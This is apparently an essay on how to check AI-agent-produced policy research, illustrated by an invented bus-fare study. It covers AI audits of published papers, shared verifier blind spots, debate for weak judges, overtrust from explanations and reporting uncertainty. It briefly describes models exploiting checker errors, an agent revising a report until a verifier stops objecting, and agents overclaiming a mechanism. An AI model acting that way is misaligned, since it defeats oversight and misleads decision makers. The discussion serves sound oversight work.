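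One supposed error was a paper's claim that its galaxy simulations matched observations. The astrophysicist Paul Torrey judged the claim perhaps generous but supported by evidence. He thought the AI's correction relied too heavily on a calibration that astronomers generally avoid. Torrey had little reason to protect the paper, because he had co-written a critique of the same claim. He looked at only a few of the 872 supposed errors, so we can't tell from his findings how many were false alarms.

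Human critics make mistakes too. The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* interviews Russell Poldrack and Jan Wessel, who both made mistakes while checking a published paper for errors or correcting them.

An adjudicator should catch some of these mistakes, but the best-known audit with an adjudicator is also disputed. It covers 138 papers by Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, economists known for their estimates of inequality. In *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman*, Cowen (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra audited each paper without seeing each other's work. They recalculated the main figures from the authors' files and, where possible, from original sources such as tax statistics. A third agent then tried to refute each objection, searched for problems that both auditors had missed, and graded the problems that remained.

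The audit reported 2,035 problems. It rated 147 of them serious enough to change a headline number, and 69% of the papers had at least one such problem. Among the major and moderate errors with a clear direction, 97% overstated the paper's claim. Cowen, who credits an anonymous reader for the audit, calls for a "radical revaluation" of Saez and Zucman's research.

That seems premature. AI agents produced all of these figures, and the adjudicator was also an AI agent. The 97% is hard to interpret without a similar audit of other economists, including those who find less inequality. The adjudicator graded problems by how far they undermined a paper's main claim, so it may have treated overstatements as more serious than understatements.

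Some disagreements about this research also concern assumptions. Tax records don't show who received the income that people failed to report, so researchers have to decide how to allocate it. Gerald Auten and David Splinter disputed Saez and Zucman's approach long before the AI audit, as Marginal Revolution's *The Piketty-Saez-Zucman response to Auten and Splinter* (2023) describes. A verifier can calculate how each assumption changes the top 1%'s share of income, but that won't show which assumption is right.

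As of early December 2026, Saez and Zucman don't seem to have replied publicly to the AI audit. The audit's objections are public, so other economists can check them without waiting for a reply. The alleged arithmetic errors would be a good place to start, because recalculation can settle them.

### Blind spots that author and verifier share

Two verifiers that each find 90% of errors will together find 99% if they miss errors independently, but still only 90% if they always miss the same ones. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes a system for economic theory, gives the example of a flawed proof step that goes undetected because both the author and the verifier accept it. Surviving an attack is therefore evidence that a claim is right, but doesn't prove it.

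The 1,000 policy papers show that using many models doesn't solve this. Social Catalyst Lab describes how an ensemble of 11 models handled the project's reviews and code audits, but a later verifier still reported severe errors in 842 papers. Some of the reported errors may be false alarms, and the later verifier was probably better than the earlier reviewers.

Verifiers that read each other's work are even less independent. Newsroom America reports that nine AI adjudicators read AI-written reviews of a paper and all recommended accepting it, although a conference had rejected it. Because the adjudicators had read the same reviews, their recommendations weren't nine independent opinions, whether or not the conference was right.

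Repeated checking can make shared blind spots worse. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews 58 studies of errors by automatic checkers used in training language models. Random errors mostly slowed learning, while errors that the model could find and exploit did much more harm. Something similar could happen if an agent revises the bus-fare report until a verifier stops objecting, because any remaining errors will be ones the verifier can't detect. Whoever checks the report should keep a second verifier from another developer for the final version and not let the agent see its objections beforehand.

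Mathematics may already have this problem. The mathematician Tim Gehrunger writes in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) that many colleagues now run their drafts through an AI model before posting them. AI checks found major errors in 5.95% of 656 papers from before August 2026, but in only 1.46% of 137 papers from August and September. The papers may have improved, but authors who check their drafts with AI will mainly remove errors that AI can find, so the fall may exaggerate the improvement. The later sample is also small, with major errors found in only two papers.

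The overlap between two auditors gives a rough idea of how many errors both have missed. Once an adjudicator has removed the false alarms,

total errors ≈ errors A found × errors B found / errors both found.

If auditor A finds 5 errors in the bus-fare report, auditor B finds 4, and 2 are the same, the estimated total is 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 errors. The auditors have found 7 different errors, so about 3 remain. With such small numbers, this is only a rough guide. The estimate will be too low if the auditors tend to notice and miss the same errors, because their findings will overlap more.

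The checker can also plant a few errors in a copy of the report and see whether the verifier finds them. The planted errors should include the kinds of mistake that would matter most, such as using a comparison city that had already cut its fares.

### Whether debate helps a weaker judge

A council officer who judges a debate between two AI systems will probably know less about statistics than either. Khan and colleagues (2024) tested a similar imbalance in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two models that had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it, and a judge who hadn't read the story chose between them. Human judges were right 88% of the time and weaker models acting as judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% without a debate.

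*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks. Debate again helped judges who couldn't see the source text. When judges had the same information as the debaters, the results were mixed, and some judges did as well answering alone. Debate also worked better than having a single model argue for an answer that might be wrong, which is roughly the situation of a council that reads only the agent's report.

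Both experiments used older models and questions with known answers, so they provide limited evidence about policy reports. They suggest debate helps most when the debaters can show the judge evidence the judge hasn't seen. In a debate about the bus-fare report, one side might point to the line of code that counts people twice, and the officer could ask someone to run it. Debate is less likely to settle whether the parallel trends assumption holds, because neither side can point to a record that decides it.

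### Separating errors from assumptions

Even an excellent verifier can settle only some of the statements in a report. The checker should identify which ones before deciding what it means that the verifier found no errors.

| Statement in the bus-fare report (invented) | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| Employment rose from 50% to 52% | The original employment records |
| The sample includes people who later moved or earned more | The data and code |
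| The agent ran only the planned analyses | A complete log |
| A study in another city found that cheap fares widened job search | The text of that study |
| No large employer opened near the bus depot that year | Business records from outside the study |
| Without the fare cut, both cities would have changed by the same amount | Nothing. Earlier trends and negative controls can only make it more or less plausible |

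The statement about employers is easy to misclassify. It is either true or false, but a verifier with access only to the agent's files can't tell which. The checker should therefore give at least one verifier access to outside records.

A critic who objects to an untestable assumption should name a rival cause and estimate how much of the result it could explain. "Parallel trends may not hold" applies to every difference-in-differences study, so it gives the council nothing to investigate. A more useful objection is "The warehouse hired 250 low-income residents, which could directly account for up to 1.25 of the 2 points", because the council can then investigate how many of those people would have had jobs anyway. Until someone finds out, the adjudicator should mark the objection as unresolved rather than reject it for lack of proof or count it as an error in the report.

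## Telling the decision maker what can be relied on

After the critics finish, the checker has to tell the council which parts of the invented bus-fare report are reliable enough to act on. The agent's explanation makes this harder, because a good explanation can raise readers' confidence without improving their judgement.

### How readers respond to explanations

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the experiments that tested this, 179 people saw AI answers with a long explanation, a short one, or only a statement such as "I am somewhat sure", then estimated the chance that each answer was right. Correct answers got higher estimates than incorrect ones 54% of the time with long explanations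 and 57% with the bare statement, where chance is 50%. People's estimates improved when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. The models are old, but the finding is about how people respond to explanations.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates difficult science and maths problems with AI answers, half of them wrong. People accepted 57% of the answers when they saw no explanation and 66% when they saw a model's argument for the answer. The published rates imply that acceptance rose by 14 points for right answers and only about 4 for wrong ones, so the paper's conclusion that such explanations persuade people regardless of whether the answer is right seems too strong. Showing arguments both for and against an answer worked better, cutting acceptance of wrong answers from about 54% to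 47%. With 25 people in each group, differences this small could be due to chance.

In a larger preregistered experiment with 559 people, *Explaining Too Much* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) found that summaries of a model's reasoning raised trust but not scores on logic problems. Some results are more favourable. In one experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the type of explanation had no effect on confidence. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that explanations citing specific evidence increased appropriate changes of mind by 12%. *Explanations* (Graeber, Roth and Schesch, 2026) found that people's spoken explanations of financial decisions also helped true answers spread, though they didn't stop false ones.

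People also overrate their understanding of mechanisms. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the *illusion of explanatory depth* in 2002. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, then to explain step by step how the devices work. People lowered their ratings afterwards. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, notes that scientists may not differ much from laypeople in this respect. Before a vote, the chair could ask a councillor to explain each step between a cheaper ticket and a new job.

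A story like the agent's can persuade people even when the data contradict it. In *Causal Narratives*, Charles and Kendall (2025) showed small datasets to 1,527 people online and 103 in a laboratory. In these datasets, an action had no effect on an outcome. Some people then read a story in which the action changed a third variable, which changed the outcome. The story mentioned only patterns that were in the data, but it led people to pay for more of the useless action, even when they also saw a correct summary. When other participants wrote their own advice from such data, about half of it contained false causal claims.

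The results in *Choice with Competing Models* (Ambuehl and Thysen, 2025) are more encouraging. Participants saw two rival causal models, could look up charts of the data, and had to choose one model. The stakes were higher than in Charles and Kendall's experiments. About three fifths of participants consistently used the charts to reject wrong models. A summary for the council should therefore include the strongest rival explanation and the evidence that could decide between the two.

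### Incredible certitude

The economist Charles Manski uses the term *incredible certitude* for exact predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) lists six practices that contribute to it. One is "wishful extrapolation", or using untenable assumptions to extend a result. Another is choosing assumptions because they produce the conclusion somebody wanted.

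*The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2018) criticises the US Congressional Budget Office for giving no range with its 2017 prediction that a health bill would reduce federal deficits by $337 billion over ten years. The Office did acknowledge that the estimate was uncertain. Manski suggests that it publish a low and a high figure.

For the bus-fare study, the agent could report its 2-point estimate alongside the earlier range of 1 to 2.5 points from the two extra comparison cities. The council could then see how much of the estimate's precision comes from assuming parallel trends.

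Manski finds little evidence that people in general can't cope with uncertainty, although this is a common objection to telling officials and the public about it. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, from the European Food Safety Authority, describes mixed evidence on whether admitting uncertainty reduces public confidence. Even if it does, a council needs to know about a risk in order to weigh it.

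### A one-page summary

The summary should give separate levels of confidence for the effect, the lag and the mechanism. For example, the verifiers might have found no errors in the employment file, while nobody has yet established how much of the gain came from the new warehouse.

| Item | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Effect | Probably real (0.7). The planned analysis gives 2 points, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 3.6, if both cities would otherwise have changed by the same amount |
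| Lag | Uncertain. If the effect is real, there is a 0.6 chance that it began two to six months after the cut |
| Mechanism | Unsettled (0.5). Residents applied for more distant jobs and had more interviews there, but a growing economy could explain both |
| Strongest rival explanation | A new warehouse hired 250 low-income residents, which could directly account for up to 1.25 of the 2 points |
| Range across analyses | In 1,000 acceptable analyses, the median is 1.6 points and the middle 95% run from 0.7 to 1.9. About half meet the verdict rule |
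| Fixed in advance | The estimand, main specification, lag window, mechanism test and verdict rule. The larger gain among parents is exploratory |
| What would change the conclusion | Evidence that the warehouse's recruits would otherwise have been out of work and didn't need the bus. The effect could then fall to about 0.75 points |
| Where it applies | Low-income residents of this city in that year |

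The planned estimate of 2 points is just above the middle 95% of estimates from the other analyses. A council that needs one figure for its budget should therefore use a number closer to 1.6, unless the agent can show that its analysis is better than the others.

The probabilities are judgements, but the checker should be able to explain them. The mechanism's probability started at 0.3, and two independent pieces of evidence, each as weak as the distant applications, raise it to about 0.5. It can't be higher than the effect's probability of 0.7, because the claim that wider search raised employment includes the claim that employment rose.

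Expert readers need the summary too. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), users of an AI literature review tool rated their trust in its unchecked reports at 3.02 out of 5 on average. The study detected no difference between the 40 researchers and the 23 other users, although a sample this small could miss one.

### What existing certainty scales can express

Medical reviewers often use GRADE, a scale that rates the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. *Patient Education and Self‐Management in Adults With Temporomandibular Disorders* defines these levels by how close the true effect probably is to the estimate. Reviewers lower the rating for problems such as bias, imprecision or inconsistent results. *Guidelines on diagnosis and management of gastroesophageal reflux disease* explains that they can raise it if, for example, the effect is very large or grows with the dose.

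GRADE also links certainty to wording. *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs* gives the standard phrases. A treatment "reduces" a risk at high certainty, "probably reduces" it at moderate certainty, and "may reduce" it at low certainty. Evidence from studies without random assignment traditionally starts at low certainty, so the bus-fare report would probably say that halving fares "may raise" employment.

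Reviewers can use GRADE to rate the evidence for an effect on a mediator as well as for an effect on the final outcome. The evidence that cheap fares widen job search could be rated as high certainty, and so could the evidence that they raise employment. But GRADE has no rating for the claim that cheap fares raise employment by widening job search, and both ratings could be right even if nobody got a job by searching further away.

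The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses confidence levels to describe the quality of the evidence and how far scientists agree, and likelihood terms to express probability (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022, *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*). *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" as at least 90%.

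This system can rate a statement about a mechanism, such as "low confidence that wider search produced most of the gain". The rating doesn't show which tests the mechanism passed, so the summary still has to list them. Agreement is also a poor guide when the evidence comes from AI agents, since a thousand runs of one model may agree because they share tendencies.

### Whether the policy would work elsewhere

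A second city that wants to copy the policy needs each link in the chain to hold there too. GRADE calls differences between the situation studied and the one of interest *indirectness*. In *Comparative effectiveness of interventions to facilitate deprescription of benzodiazepines*, for example, the reviewers expected to treat most evidence from before 2000 on non-drug interventions as indirect, partly because mailed leaflets may work less well in the digital age. For the bus-fare policy, the second council could check the following:

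| Link | What must be true in the second city |
|---|---|
| Fare cut → cheaper travel | Low-income residents pay full fares now and live near a bus route |
| Cheaper travel → wider job search | The fare is what keeps people from looking further away, rather than journey time or childcare |
| Wider job search → employment | Distant employers have suitable vacancies, and buses run at the right hours |

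Suppose the council thinks that, if the mechanism is real in the first city, there is a 0.8 chance that all three links would hold in its own city. The chance that the mechanism is real in the first city and would work in the council's city is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

People may also respond differently to a different version of the policy. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people change their behaviour when their expectations change. Economists call this the *Lucas critique*. Suppose the first council promised to keep fares low permanently, while the second announces a one-year trial. Both cities charge the same fare for now, but residents of the second may turn down distant jobs because they couldn't afford the journey after the trial. The first city's data can't show how people would respond to a temporary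 cut.

The critique applies most strongly to causal links that depend on what people expect. The timetable will still determine whether a bus reaches an industrial estate by eight in the morning, whatever residents expect future fares to be.

### What checking is worth

Suppose that copying the policy would cost the second council 10 million and produce benefits worth 30 million if the mechanism holds there, or nothing if it doesn't. At a probability of 0.4,

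expected gain = 0.4 × 30 − 10 = 2 million.

With perfect information, the council would copy the policy only if it would work. Its expected gain would be 0.4 × (30 − 10) = 8 million, so the information is worth 8 − 2 = 6 million. This equals the 0.6 chance of failure multiplied by the 10 million the council would avoid wasting.

If the agent's report presents the mechanism as established, a council that believes the report will use 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 instead of 0.4.

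| Amounts in millions (invented) | Probability 0.4 | Overclaimed probability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain from copying now | 2 | 14 |
| Expected gain with perfect information | 8 | 16 |
| Value of perfect information | 6 | 2 |
| Value of an imperfect pilot | 3.8 | 0 |

Overclaiming therefore makes the policy look better and checking look less worthwhile. Manski similarly argues that policymakers who think their predictions are accurate won't see the value of new research.

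The last row of the table is for a pilot that would confirm the mechanism 80% of the time if it holds and 10% of the time if it doesn't. If the probability that the mechanism holds is 0.4, the council would copy the policy only after a positive result, and its expected gain would rise from 2 million to 5.8 million, before the cost of the pilot. If the probability is 0.8, even a negative result would only lower it to about 0.47. That is still above one third (10/30), the probability above which copying has a positive expected gain, so the council would copy the policy whatever the pilot found.

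Finding this break-even point is an example of *threshold analysis*, which *Economic Evaluation of Environmental Health Interventions to Support Decision Making* describes as finding the value an input needs to change the decision. It is useful when people can't agree on a probability. If one adviser says 0.4 and another says 0.6, both estimates support copying the policy, although the advisers should disagree about how much to spend on checking it first.

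Overclaiming can make checking seem more valuable than it is. If the true probability were 0.1, perfect information would be worth 2 million, but an agent that claimed 0.3 would make it seem worth 6 million. Overclaiming discourages checking most when it moves the probability well above the break-even point.

### Matching the checks to the decision

A council should spend no more on checking than the information is worth, which depends on the stakes and on how easily the council can reverse its decision. If the second council could tell that the policy was failing and stop after spending 1 million, perfect information would be worth only about 0.6 million.

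A fare cut may be harder to reverse than it seems, because the council has to recognise that the cut has failed before it can end it. In the earlier example of a slow-acting fare cut, the average effect over the first six months was only 0.17 points, which would be very hard to detect. Pilots have limits too. *A framework for the analysis of self-confirming policies* warns that large policy experiments can be very costly and that the results of small ones may not apply elsewhere. The Lucas critique also applies to a short pilot if residents know that the low fares will end.

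Some checks are cheap enough for almost any decision. In the experiments described earlier, an AI verifier checked claims for about a dollar each, and 60 agents ran about 6,000 analyses for about $100. Even for a small decision, someone should open the cited sources, apply the verdict rule, and run a verifier from another developer.

If several million is at stake, the council should also pay people to recalculate the result from the original records and ask local experts about rival causes. A decision that is hard to undo, such as building a bus depot or signing a ten-year contract, can justify a pilot that tests the mechanism. But if the pilot's fees and the benefits lost while waiting would exceed 3.8 million, the council should decide without it.

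### Acting on an effect whose mechanism is unknown

A council can have good reason to act before anyone knows why something works, as Semmelweis did with hand-washing. If randomised trials had found that cheap fares raised employment in nine of ten varied cities, a council in a similar city would have a better case for introducing cheap fares than if it had only a convincing explanation of how they raised employment in one city.

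The calculation above also assumes that the policy produces nothing unless the agent's mechanism holds. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that wider search wouldn't work in the second city, but that residents would spend their savings on childcare and the policy would still produce benefits worth 15 million. The expected gain is then

0.4 × 30 + 0.3 × 15 − 10 = 6.5 million.

If the council only has to decide whether to copy the policy, learning which of the two mechanisms was at work would be worth nothing, because copying would pay under either. Learning whether either would work would still be worth up to 3 million. Which mechanism was at work matters if the council is also considering a cash grant, which might help parents more cheaply but wouldn't get anyone to a distant job.

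A council that acts without knowing the mechanism should keep its policy as close as possible to the one that worked, including the fares, the hours and the promise about how long they will last. Before the launch, it should also decide what to measure, when to measure it, and what result would make it stop the policy.
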